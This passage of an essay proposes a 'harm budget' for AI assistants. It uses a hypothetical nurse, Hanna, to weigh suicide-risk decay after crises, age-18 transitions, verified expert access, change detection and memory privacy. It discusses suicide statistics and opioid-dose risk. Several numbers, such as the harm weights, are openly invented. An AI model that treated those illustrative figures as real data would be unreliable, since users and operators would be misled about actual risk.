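The column shows only the shape of a possible schedule, because the starting value of 2 is invented and suicide rates don't measure how much harm an answer does. Hanna has not been in hospital, so her risk may follow a different course. The decline may also be less steep outside Finland. The Finnish rate for the whole first week was about ten times the second-year rate. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled rates of about 2,950 in the first week and 494 over one to five years, a sixfold fall.

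Risk remains well above normal in the second year. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* puts a rate of about 3,000 at 200 to 300 times the global average, so a rate of 478 would be 30 to 50 times that average. Some of these people were probably at high risk before they entered hospital and would need a weight above 1 even without a recent crisis.

### How long to tighten the budget

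Two periods seem necessary. A high weight could apply for at least a day after each sign of suicidal thinking, because the desire to die still had some predictive value after most of a day. A lower weight could then decline over about three months, by which point only about 5% of the original excess remains in the Finnish figures.

A weight applies to each answer, so it should follow the daily risk. In the Finnish study, 58% of the suicides happened after the first three months because that later period was much longer, even though the risk on any one day was lower. The later deaths are a reason to continue support, but not to treat every answer in the second year as if Hanna had just left hospital.

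A declining weight also uses much less of the budget than a constant one. If the assistant ordinarily did 0.1 units of harm a day, it would use 9 units in 90 days. It would use about 11.5 with the weights in the table and 18 with a constant weight of 2. If the user had 30 units left for the rest of her life, the constant weight would use more than half of them, much of that after the danger had fallen.

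The extra weight could lapse automatically or stay until someone reviews Hanna's case. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a related OpenAI measure that uses a form of automatic lapse. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or danger to others, and ChatGPT uses them when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on how long the earlier context should affect replies.

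The case for review is that people differ widely from the average, so a fixed date will be too early for some and too late for others. Ryberg and colleagues found that about 68% of the variation in suicidal thoughts was between patients, and nothing they measured before discharge predicted whose thoughts would fade.

But a review may not detect the difference. Berge and colleagues examined the records of 140 people in Sweden who killed themselves within three months of leaving psychiatric care. Half died within 32 days. At the last consultation in hospital, doctors had recorded an overall judgment of suicide risk for 110 of them and rated the risk as elevated for only 35. These ratings did not predict how soon the patients died. Everyone in the study died, so it can't show how well doctors distinguish people who will die from those who won't. Still, it gives little reason to think that an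 AI operator could tell from a single review that Hanna is safe.

Requiring a review before the weight can fall has another drawback. If Hanna has to show that she is well before she can get ordinary answers again, she has a reason to hide how she feels. And if nobody does the review, one bad month at 29 could still limit the answers she gets at 40.

The weight should therefore lapse on a set date unless new evidence extends it, and each extension should have its own end date. Before lowering the weight, the assistant could ask Hanna how she is doing. It shouldn't treat silence as proof of recovery, since she may have stopped writing because she feels worse. But silence alone shouldn't extend the weight either, because the Finnish rates fell over time across the whole group.

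### What ChatGPT does when a user turns 18

An agent doesn't need to estimate how long adulthood will last. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August 2026. Users get this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if ChatGPT's system estimates that they are under 18. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, it can't claim to be conscious or to have feelings for the user, and it can interrupt long sessions with reminders to take a break. When a teenager links an account to a parent's, OpenAI also reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay.

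According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, ChatGPT notifies the user and any linked parent about a week before the user turns 18. It reminds the user on the day or shortly before. The teenage protections stay on until the change.

On the day, ChatGPT turns those protections off by default and opens the adult features. The link to the parent ends, so the parent can no longer manage the account or receive safety notifications. Quiet hours, when a parent can block access, also end. The account's other settings stay the same.

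The new adult can then restore some protection. The "Reduce sensitive content" setting adds a filter that restores only part of what the teenage version provided. The user can also name a trusted contact or accept a new invitation from a parent. OpenAI is still gradually introducing the automatic change, which depends on the system having the right age. If the change comes too early, only the teenager can correct it, by verifying their age.

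In a harm budget, the weights that protected the teenager would fall to 1 in a single day. ChatGPT has no past charges, but the operator of a harm budget would have to decide whether charges from childhood still count.

### Harm from childhood

Suppose the assistant gave Hanna 20 risky answers before she turned 18 and counted each with a weight of 2, using 40 units of her harm budget. She enters adulthood with 60 units left, while a friend who first opens the assistant at 18 has 100. It seems unfair that Hanna should get fewer frank answers as an adult because the assistant harmed her as a child.

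Cancelling the charges would raise the limit on total harm to her from 100 to 140. It would also give the operator a bad incentive, because if charges disappear on a date known in advance, harm to a 17-year-old has almost no consequences for the operator.

Childhood harm should therefore still count, but the operator can arrange the budget more fairly because the date Hanna turns 18 is known. When she first opens the assistant, the operator can set aside 25 units for the years before 18 and 75 for the years after. She then reaches adulthood with at least 75 units, however the assistant used the first part, and the total stays within 100. The assistant has to be more careful during her childhood, when it could give her 12 risky answers with a weight of 2 each, instead of 20 such answers. Nobody has to revise this budget when she turns 18, because the original promise included the change.

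US radiation rules once used a gradual version of this idea. Until the 1990s, an employer could exceed the ordinary quarterly limit for a worker only if the worker's accumulated dose in millisieverts stayed within

50 × (N − 18)

where N was the worker's age in years. The allowance was zero at 18, 50 at 19 and 550 at 29. An operator could release Hanna's adult budget in the same way, with a few units each year, so that the assistant could not use a lifetime's allowance in her first year as an adult. The weakness of the formula was that allowances built up. With a quarterly maximum of 30 mSv, an older worker with little previous exposure could receive 120 mSv in one year. A budget that releases units gradually still needs a limit on how fast the assistant can use them.

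### A sudden step or a gradual change

Other age limits change in one step. The NRC sets the annual radiation dose limit for workers under 18 at a tenth of the adult limit, so it rises from 5 to 50 mSv when they turn 18. Since 2025, Great Britain has limited stakes on online slot games to £2 per spin for adults under 25 and £5 for people aged 25 or over. The British rule adds a second age threshold in adulthood, because people can play at 18 but don't get the full limit until 25.

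Neither of these is a lifetime cap. The slots limit applies to each spin, so a player who lost heavily at 24 has the same £5 limit at 25 as one who never played. A harm budget with forward revaluation would still count the earlier harm.

Using a sudden change in the weight to approximate a gradual one can distort the total only slightly. Suppose the harm of a risky answer to Hanna falls steadily from 2 units at 16 to 1 unit at 20, and she gets ten such answers a year. The true total over the four years is 60 units. Counting 2 units per answer until she is 18 and 1 unit afterwards also gives 60, because the overcount in the first half cancels the undercount in the second. If she gets twice as many answers a year after 18, when more subjects become available, the true total is 85 and the two-weight method gives 80.

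The bigger problem is the first few months after Hanna turns eighteen. On her birthday, an answer does 1.5 units of harm but the budget records 1. Any limit on the harm of a single answer or a single night also loosens that day, although she is no less susceptible than she was the day before.

Hanna's legal status, however, changes overnight when she turns 18. She gains the right to make many decisions for herself, and an assistant that withheld adult subjects because she might still be impressionable would be denying her that right. It makes sense to open those subjects in one step and to let the less intrusive safeguards fade over a year or so unless she turns them off. A break reminder is only a small inconvenience to an adult, and a rule against the assistant claiming to have feelings for her removes nothing she needs to make her own choices. ChatGPT, by contrast, turns the teenage protections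 off by default, and the new adult can turn some of them back on.

### Knowledge and permission

New expertise can justify two different changes. Hanna's training may make an answer less dangerous to her because she understands it better. A professional role may also justify giving someone access to information that could be dangerous to other people. The verified-access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2026 mainly concern this kind of access.

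OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the company's computer security programme as a framework based on identity and trust. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, along with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that is more permissive for vetted users. Axios described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

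Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. They show a government photo ID and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle level is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security. It requires evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports, and covers at most 75 people. The highest level covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Some acts, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

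In biology, OpenAI offers access mainly to institutions. It limits GPT‑Rosalind to organisations that do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict access to approved users (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Under OpenAI's separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, models can give selected institutions more detail on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses, but help with weapons is still blocked.

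An operator can't learn from this verification how vulnerable the user is. Anthropic asks applicants about their identity, work and security controls, and has no reason to ask about their sleep or marriage. A security tester with the highest level of access may still be deeply in debt or dangerously lonely. Verification should therefore not change the tester's own harm budget. If an answer helps the tester damage someone else's computer, that harm should count against a separate limit that protects the computer's owner.

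Who bears the harm also affects how much proof an operator should demand. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it rerouted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic then retrained its filter, which cut rerouted requests by about 85% in tests. Users could get more help with symptoms, laboratory results and clinical tasks without first joining a verification programme. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted because a malicious user could use them to harm other people. Anthropic later opened a verification programme for life-science professionals.

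A similar distinction would suit a harm budget. If Hanna exaggerates her knowledge of drugs and misreads an answer about her own prescription, she is the most likely to be harmed. The operator can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence of expertise before lowering the weight than it would need before helping someone work with a dangerous virus. But it still needs some evidence, since a 16-year-old can claim to be a nurse, and a real nurse's mistakes may harm her patients.

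### A nurse in crisis

At 29 Hanna is in a crisis and also has expertise, and both concern the same subject. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply their weights. This can go badly wrong because an answer about opioids can harm her in more than one way. She might misunderstand it or use it to hurt herself.

Suppose such an answer, given to an ordinary adult, has an expected harm of 0.8 units from misunderstanding and 0.2 units from deliberate misuse. Nursing knowledge cuts the harm from misunderstanding by three quarters but doubles the harm from deliberate misuse, because Hanna knows more about what drugs do and may have access to them at work. A crisis multiplies the risk of deliberate misuse by ten.

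| | Misunderstanding | Deliberate misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Nurse | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary adult in crisis | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Nurse in crisis | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Multiplying the nurse's weight by the crisis weight gives 0.6 × 2.8, or about 1.7, but the actual harm is 4.2 units, two and a half times as much. The product is too low because the nurse's weight is mostly a discount for being less likely to misunderstand the answer, and misunderstanding is no longer the main danger in a crisis. Her expertise, which ordinarily makes the answer safer for her than for other adults, then makes it more dangerous.

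These numbers are invented, and the evidence for them is indirect. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of studies that track suicidal thoughts in real time, notes that moving from thoughts to an attempt also requires "acquired capability", such as less fear of death and more tolerance of pain. Professional knowledge of drugs is a different kind of capability, but it could matter for a similar reason. Aaltonen and colleagues found no sign that education protects people after a hospital stay for depression. From the second week to the end of the first year, patients with a college-level education had suicide rates 65% to 82% higher than those with only basic schooling, after adjustment for income, severity of illness and other factors. That comparison covers every profession, so it doesn't show the effect of nursing knowledge.

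It does seem enough to reject the idea that an expert needs less protection in a crisis. While the crisis lasts, the operator should replace the nurse's discount on drug questions with a weight estimated for the combination of expertise and crisis. The operator can keep her status as a nurse on record, because she still has her knowledge. When the crisis weight lapses, the operator can restore the ordinary weight of 0.6 without checking her qualifications again.

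But if the assistant refuses every question about opioid doses during the divorce, Hanna may make a mistake at work that harms a patient. Anthropic lets organisations assign its cyber access to particular roles or workspaces, and a hospital could similarly provide a clinical tool that answers dose questions during her shifts. Her private assistant could then be more cautious at night. She could still open the clinical tool in a crisis, so the separation works better if that tool gives the dose for a named patient's prescription and does not answer open questions about what a drug can do.

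### One budget or several

Existing products already treat subjects separately. Anthropic's cyber verification changes only its computer security safeguards, so verified users still face its biology restrictions. OpenAI uses its notes on past danger only for self-harm and harm to others. An operator could go further and give Hanna separate harm budgets for drugs, money, relationships and everything else.

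If each subject had its own harm budget, years of slightly bad financial advice from the assistant could not use up the budget for medical questions. A user's new qualification would also affect only the budget for its own field.

But separate budgets can stop the assistant from helping when it is needed. Suppose each of four subjects has 25 units and the assistant has used all 25 for relationships. On the night Hanna has nobody to call, it has no units left for talking about her divorce, even if the other three budgets are unspent. If the operator avoids this by giving each subject 100 units, the limit on total harm to her rises to 400.

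Separate budgets also work worst for questions that span several topics, which are likely to be the most dangerous ones. The nurse's question about opioids may concern drugs, work and suicide at once. If the assistant can choose which budget the question counts against, it can count it only against the work budget and leave the others untouched.

A better budget would keep one total, weight each subject differently, and set lower limits within that total for a few dangerous subjects. An answer would count once towards the total and also towards every lower limit that applies to it. The NRC similarly limits a radiation worker's whole-body dose and sets separate limits for the skin and the lens of the eye, so a worker can be under one limit and over another.

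Suppose Hanna's total is 100 units, with a limit of 25 for answers about drugs. The assistant has used 70 units, 17 of them for drugs, so it has 30 left overall and 8 for drugs. Each answer about opioids during the crisis uses 4.2 units, so the total alone would allow seven more. The drug limit allows only one, and a limit on the harm of any single answer might rule out even that. If the assistant declined to discuss doses, it would still have all 30 units for talking to her about the divorce and helping her reach someone who can be with her that night.

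## How reliably can a change be detected?

All these rules assume that the operator knows Hanna's situation has changed. She may never mention that her marriage has ended or that she has stopped sleeping. The assistant then has to infer the change from weak signs that also occur in ordinary weeks.

### A running score

Suppose the sign is that Hanna writes to the assistant between two and five in the morning at least once in a week. This happens in one week out of ten in ordinary times and in four out of ten in a crisis. One such week is weak evidence of a crisis, but several close together are stronger evidence. The standard way to add up this evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes along with its alternatives.

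Each week the method divides the probability of what happened if Hanna has changed (f₁) by its probability if she has not (f₀), and adds the natural logarithm of the ratio to a score:

Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁ / f₀) )

A week with the sign adds ln(0.4 / 0.1), or 1.39, to the score, and a week without it adds ln(0.6 / 0.9), or −0.41. The method raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, here 3.

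| Week | Did she write at night? | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | No | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Yes | +1.39 | 2.37 |
| 4 | Yes | +1.39 | 3.75, alarm |

The score has a floor of zero so that quiet years don't delay the detection of a later crisis. Without it, an ordinary year would lower the score by about 12 points, and a crisis would then take about nine months to bring it back to where it started.

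A simpler method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest observation, like a filter that checks each message separately. Xie and colleagues note that ignoring past observations loses information, which matters most when the change is small. CUSUM uses past observations but can also react at once to strong evidence. If Hanna wrote something 50 times more likely in a crisis than outside one, that message alone would add 3.9 to her score and raise the alarm.

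### Speed against false alarms

A lower threshold detects a crisis sooner but causes more false alarms. If the score starts at zero, the averages for Hanna's night-time messages are as follows.

| Threshold | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks from change to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 58 | 6 |
| 3 | 190 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 450 | 12 |

The alarm in week four was therefore lucky. With a threshold of 3, the assistant would usually need more than two months to notice the change, and it would still raise a false alarm every three or four years. If Hanna received three risky answers a week, and each did 2 units of harm while the assistant recorded only 1, her record would understate the harm by about 28 units when the alarm came.

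The operator can recover some of this because CUSUM also estimates that the change began just after the score was last at zero. In the example that is week one, so the operator could correct the record by recounting the answers from then on at the crisis weight, although this can't undo the harm.

When false alarms are rare, the detection delay is roughly the logarithm of the time between them, divided by the average weekly rise in the score after the change. For Hanna's sign, the score rises by an average of 0.31 a week. If a crisis raised the chance of a night-time message only from 0.1 to 0.2, the score would rise by an average of 0.044 a week, and detection would take about seven times as long for the same rate of false alarms.

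No formula can avoid the trade-off between delay and false alarms. A slightly modified CUSUM gives the shortest possible delay in the worst case for any given rate of false alarms. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, no method gives the shortest delay for every possible date of the change. The CUSUM result assumes that weeks are independent and that both probabilities are known. An operator could learn Hanna's ordinary habits from her history, but if she has never had a crisis before, it would have to guess from other people's crises what hers would look like.

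### Charts of real people's moods

Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, tested a method closely related to CUSUM on 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Participants rated their restlessness five times a day for four months. Each person's ratings from the first 28 days set a personal limit, and the method raised an alarm if a weighted average of later ratings rose above it.

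The chart raised an alarm for 15 of the 22 people whose depression returned and for 5 of the 19 who stayed well. In 10 of the 15 correct cases, the alarm came at least a month before the relapse, which would be enough time to help someone. False alarms were about as frequent as expected. Smit and Snippe had set the limit to allow one false alarm every 318 days on average, which should affect about a quarter of healthy people over three months.

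Three quarters of the chart's alarms were correct in this group of patients, more than half of whom relapsed. In a group where only 5% relapsed, about 12% of the alarms would be correct.

Ordinary events can hide a real change or imitate one. Hanna is a nurse, so a message at four in the morning may only mean that she is on a night shift. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) simulated daily mood ratings in which bad events and weekends also affected people's mood. When the chart allowed for these, it detected depression up to 16 days earlier with about the same rate of false alarms. The gain was largest when bad events had a strong effect. An assistant could make a similar gain with Hanna only if it knew her shifts.

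Charts also seem to work better when people report how they feel than when software tracks their behavior. In *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026) tracked the phone locations of 28 people with bipolar disorder for about a year. No measure of movement both detected at least 70% of episodes and avoided false alarms on at least 70% of the other days. They cite earlier work on the same patients in which self-reported mood detected current episodes better than passive tracking did, although predicting future episodes remained difficult.

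### When the change is rare

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results in one week would be:

| | Planning or intent | Neither | Total |
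|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| No alarm | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

Only about 12% of the alarms are correct. Catching every case would raise this to just 13%, while cutting the false alarms from 1% of other users to 0.1% would raise it to 57%. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases. The 0.15% is also uncertain, because the event is so rare that small differences in how OpenAI measures it can change the estimate considerably.

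Errors also accumulate when the detector runs every week. If they were independent, 41% of users who were never in danger would set off at least one false alarm in a year. In practice they probably cluster, so that someone writing a crime novel sets off the detector every week and most people never do.

Many of the changes that matter to a harm budget are much more common than suicidal planning. If 5% of users were going through a divorce or a serious illness at any time, 83% of the alarms from a detector with the same accuracy would be correct. But people going through a divorce are harder to distinguish from other users than people planning suicide are, so the detector would probably be less accurate.

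### How sure to be before acting

An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that Hanna is in a crisis, and suppose that missing a crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the assistant does nothing, the expected cost is 20 × p. If it acts, the expected cost is 1 × (1 − p). Acting is better when

20p > 1 − p

or when p is above 1/21, which is about 5%. The detector's 12% is well above that.

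The same calculation can set the threshold for a running score. Hanna's score of 3.75 in week four means her messages were about 43 times as likely if she had been in a crisis since week one as if she had not. If the chance of such a crisis was 0.15% to begin with, it was 1.6% in week three and is now about 6%, which is just enough to act on.

The factor of 20 is a judgment about a particular response. A miss does only as much harm as the response would have prevented, so the probability needed to justify a response is higher if it rarely helps and lower if it imposes little burden. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* models the risk of self-harm among people in the Australian state of New South Wales who take prescribed medication for opioid dependence. With a threshold of 0.15%, the model would select 5,160 of 28,000 people a month for targeted screening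 or prevention. If its probabilities are accurate, that threshold makes sense only if a miss is more than 600 times as bad as contacting someone unnecessarily. That ratio may be reasonable for a phone call but would be far too high for a hospital admission.

### How well software predicts suicide

The largest body of evidence on detection comes from attempts to predict suicide from health records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms flagged about 46% of people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, and correctly left 93% to 95% of the others unflagged. A high-risk classification was right about 6% of the time for suicide and 17% for self-harm. In the general population, where about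 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, it would be right for suicide at most 0.1% of the time.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are no better than the older questionnaires and are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Only 3 of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so accuracy in ordinary use may be even lower.

By the rule above, an alarm that is right 6% of the time would justify acting if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The disagreement is partly about what acting means. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which just contacting patients could be cost-effective even if the algorithm caught only 17% of cases. They reply that this would leave out most of the people who will harm themselves, many of whom would also have benefited. They would give everyone treated in hospital for self-harm an assessment and follow-up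 care, without sorting them by risk. An operator could similarly give every user the protections that have few drawbacks, such as a limit on the harm of a single answer, and use its detector only to decide who gets more protection.

These algorithms also have a harder task than an assistant does. They predict an event months ahead from records other people made, while the assistant needs to assess how Hanna is tonight and can use her own words.

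### How well chatbots notice distress

Chatbots seem good at noticing distress when people express it openly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME story, reports that the weakness is in how they respond. According to UA.News' summary of the story, *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, the data company Scale AI had 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 conversations and tested 25 leading models on them. In about 35% of the tests, the model noticed the user's distress but offered no useful resource, such as a helpline. Results were worse in long conversations.

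Less obvious signs are harder to detect. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes the company Mpathic's test of six major models. The test included 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed slowly, as it would in the case of Hanna's sleepless weeks.

Both tests score replies, and neither shows how often a detector in daily use is right. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in October 2025 gave a reply that met the company's standard 91% of the time. An operator would also need to know the share of real crises that ChatGPT misses and the share of its alarms that are false, which the post reporting this result doesn't give. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI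 acknowledges that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is and lets through content it should have blocked.

Experts disagree, so even a perfect detector would be hard to verify. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

ChatGPT's alerts to parents performed poorly in an outside test. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's, and held conversations that escalated to explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. None produced an alert within an hour. Longer-running accounts produced four alerts in total, after hundreds of prompts on sensitive topics over several weeks. Fowler (2026), a member of the group's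 testing institute, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI later said its systems can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, but that the testers also saw failures long after that.

The alerts seemed to depend more on an account's history than on how serious any one message was. That would be sensible for weak signs such as late hours, but not for an explicit plan, which should be enough to trigger an alert by itself.

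### Guessing a user's age

Age should be easier to detect than distress, because it changes on a known date and a document can prove it. But many users give a false date of birth or none, so ChatGPT estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds the user's stated age.

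OpenAI's estimate of a user's age can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version of ChatGPT for months may find their account switched to the teenage version, even if they gave an adult date of birth. ChatGPT then emails the user an invitation to prove their age with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Once they have done so, OpenAI stops estimating their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults whom the system had mistaken for teenagers. Some felt that having to prove their age invaded their privacy.

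These mistakes result partly from a judgment about which error is worse. OpenAI conceded in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that even the best systems will sometimes struggle to predict age, and said it would use the teenage version whenever it was unsure. If, for example, treating a child as an adult is 20 times as bad as treating an adult as a child, ChatGPT should open the adult version only when it is more than about 95% sure that the user is an adult.

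OpenAI's posts and help page give no error rate. The only figure is second-hand, from Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. That figure predates the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and there seems to be no figure for how often adults are classed as minors. Child safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* asked for independent testing and more openness about how the safeguards work.

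The missing figure matters because it affects what share of the people given the teenage version are adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system detects 88% of minors but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would flag 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. Of the 867 accounts it didn't flag, 12 would belong to minors. The system would be right about nearly 99% of those accounts, above the 95% it needs, but 12 of the 100 minors would have no teenage protections. It therefore has to apply the 95% test to each account separately.

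Common Sense Media's test suggests that ChatGPT doesn't always move an account to its teenage version when the user appears to be a minor. Over a week, testers sent 982 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning middle school, puberty and homework, and eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts. A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use, but someone who keeps saying she is 13 can hardly be more than 95% likely to be an adult. The test can't give an error rate, because the prompts came from only a handful of accounts.

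A harm budget could fail in the same way. The assistant might express sympathy to Hanna about her divorce while a separate system kept counting its answers to her against the budget at the ordinary weight.

### Change the budget or ask a question?

When an alarm is uncertain, the assistant can adjust the weight slightly. If there is a 12% chance that Hanna is in a crisis that doubles the harm of an answer from 1 unit to 2, the expected harm is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 2, or 1.12 units, and the assistant can deduct that amount from the budget. Across many users, the deductions would be about right if the probabilities were accurate. For a user who really is in a crisis, each deduction would be 0.88 units too low until the operator found out and recounted the answers.

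Expected harm is a poor guide to the most dangerous answers. By the earlier figures, an answer about opioid doses does 0.6 units of harm to a nurse in ordinary times and 4.2 in a crisis. With a 12% chance of crisis, the expected harm is about 1 unit, so the answer would pass a limit of 2 units per answer. While an alarm is unresolved, the assistant should instead compare the crisis figure for such answers with the limit. This will usually delay a nurse who is not in crisis, which is another reason to resolve the alarm quickly.

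The quickest way to find out whether Hanna is in a crisis is to ask her. Suppose 70% of people in a crisis would say so if the assistant asked kindly, and 2% of other people would say yes by mistake. Starting from 12%, a yes raises the probability that Hanna is in a crisis to 83%, and a no lowers it to 4%. The operator would learn more from a single question than from months of watching when she writes. Asking also puts little burden on users. With false alarms for 1% of users a week, someone who was never in a crisis would get the question about once every two years.

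The numbers depend on people answering honestly. If only half of those in a crisis admitted it, the probability of a crisis would be about 6% after a no, and the assistant should stay careful for a while. Hanna is less likely to be honest if she expects to lose ordinary conversation by saying yes, so the assistant should respond to a yes with more support.

A suicidal episode can pass within hours, while a weekly score takes months to react. If a user explicitly states an intent to die by suicide, the agent should therefore respond immediately and raise the weight, whatever the running score is. The score suits slower changes, such as weeks of lost sleep. When it triggers an alarm for one of these, the agent should normally ask the user about it before making a lasting change to the weight.

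An alarm alone should never trigger full revaluation, which can immediately put an account over its limit. With only 12% of alarms correct, the agent would wrongly revalue about seven people's accounts for every one it revalued correctly. An unnecessary question takes the user only a few seconds to answer.

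## How little must the system know and keep?

If Hanna tells the assistant that her marriage has ended, the operator has to decide what to write down. A lifetime budget needs a lasting record, because without one the assistant would start again from 100 units in every conversation. But a record detailed enough to protect Hanna when she is vulnerable also reveals her weak points to anyone who reads it.

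### A map of weak points

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes the danger of an AI system keeping too much. People forget most of what they say to each other, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An AI system can keep everything a user says and search it years later. With each conversation, the company behind the system can build a fuller picture of the user's fears, temptations and money troubles, which the paper calls "vulnerability accumulation". The company could use that picture to manipulate her or deepen her emotional dependence, and a thief could steal it.

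They expect the effects to be worst in long, high-stakes relationships that cover many subjects, and for users who are ill, anxious or short of money. These are also the people who most need a harm budget. The paper reports no experiments, so its claims are hypotheses. One is that some memory helps people, but keeping everything for years across many subjects makes them worse off. Another is that people censor themselves when they know a system will remember. If that is right, a detailed record could defeat its own purpose by leading Hanna to stop mentioning her sleepless nights.

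Dorri and Zwick recommend limits on how long systems keep memories, controls that let users reset them, and barriers between subjects. The rule for revising a harm budget determines how far a system can adopt these measures and still maintain the budget.

### What each rule needs

| Rule | What the operator must keep | What it must learn when the person changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | Nothing from before | The new weight |
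| Carry-over | The remaining budget and the existing weight | Nothing |
| Forward revaluation | The remaining budget and the current weight | The new weight |
| Full revaluation | The total spent at the ordinary weight, split by kind of harm if the weights differ | The new weight for each kind |

The operator can't do a full revaluation from the remaining budget alone. Suppose Hanna has 40 of her 100 units left. The assistant may have given her 60 answers at 1 unit each, or 40 at 1 unit each and another 10 at 2 units each during an earlier crisis. Forward revaluation treats the two histories alike. But if a lasting change now doubles the weight to 2 units per answer, full revaluation recounts the first history as 120 units and the second as 100, so the operator has to know which one is hers.

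Splitting the count by subject matters when a change affects only one subject. If 15 of 60 ordinary answers concerned drugs and only the weight for drugs doubles, the recounted total is 45 + 30 = 75 units. Without the split, the operator would know only that the total is between 60 and 120.

Forward revaluation has a privacy advantage because the operator can delete the weight used for an answer once the assistant has deducted that answer's units from the budget. When Hanna's crisis ends, the operator can overwrite the crisis weight. The record will then show that she has 20 fewer units, but not whether she received ten answers in a crisis or twenty in an ordinary year. A full history of her weights would reveal when she had been in crisis.

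An operator can apply any of the rules without transcripts once the assistant has charged each answer to the budget, though some related tasks require an extra number or two. To limit fresh starts, the operator has to count them. To correct for a crisis it discovers late, it needs a subtotal of recent charges. If it uses the running score from Hanna's night-time messages, it can reset this subtotal whenever the score returns to zero. If she received three risky answers a week and the alarm came in week four, the subtotal would be 12 units, and a crisis weight of 2 would add another 12.

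Appeals are harder because someone has to read the answer that Hanna thinks the assistant charged wrongly. Dorri and Zwick warn about disputes in which the customer has only her memory to set against the company's archive. The operator could keep the text for a month so that she can challenge a charge, and offer her a copy before deleting it. Deleting it protects her only if the operator doesn't keep the same conversations elsewhere for other purposes.

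### Letting Hanna hold the balance

The operator may not even need to know the balance. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), a draft protocol by two Google researchers, describes credits that a user keeps on her own device. It is meant for prepaid services and usage limits, but the arithmetic also suits a harm budget.

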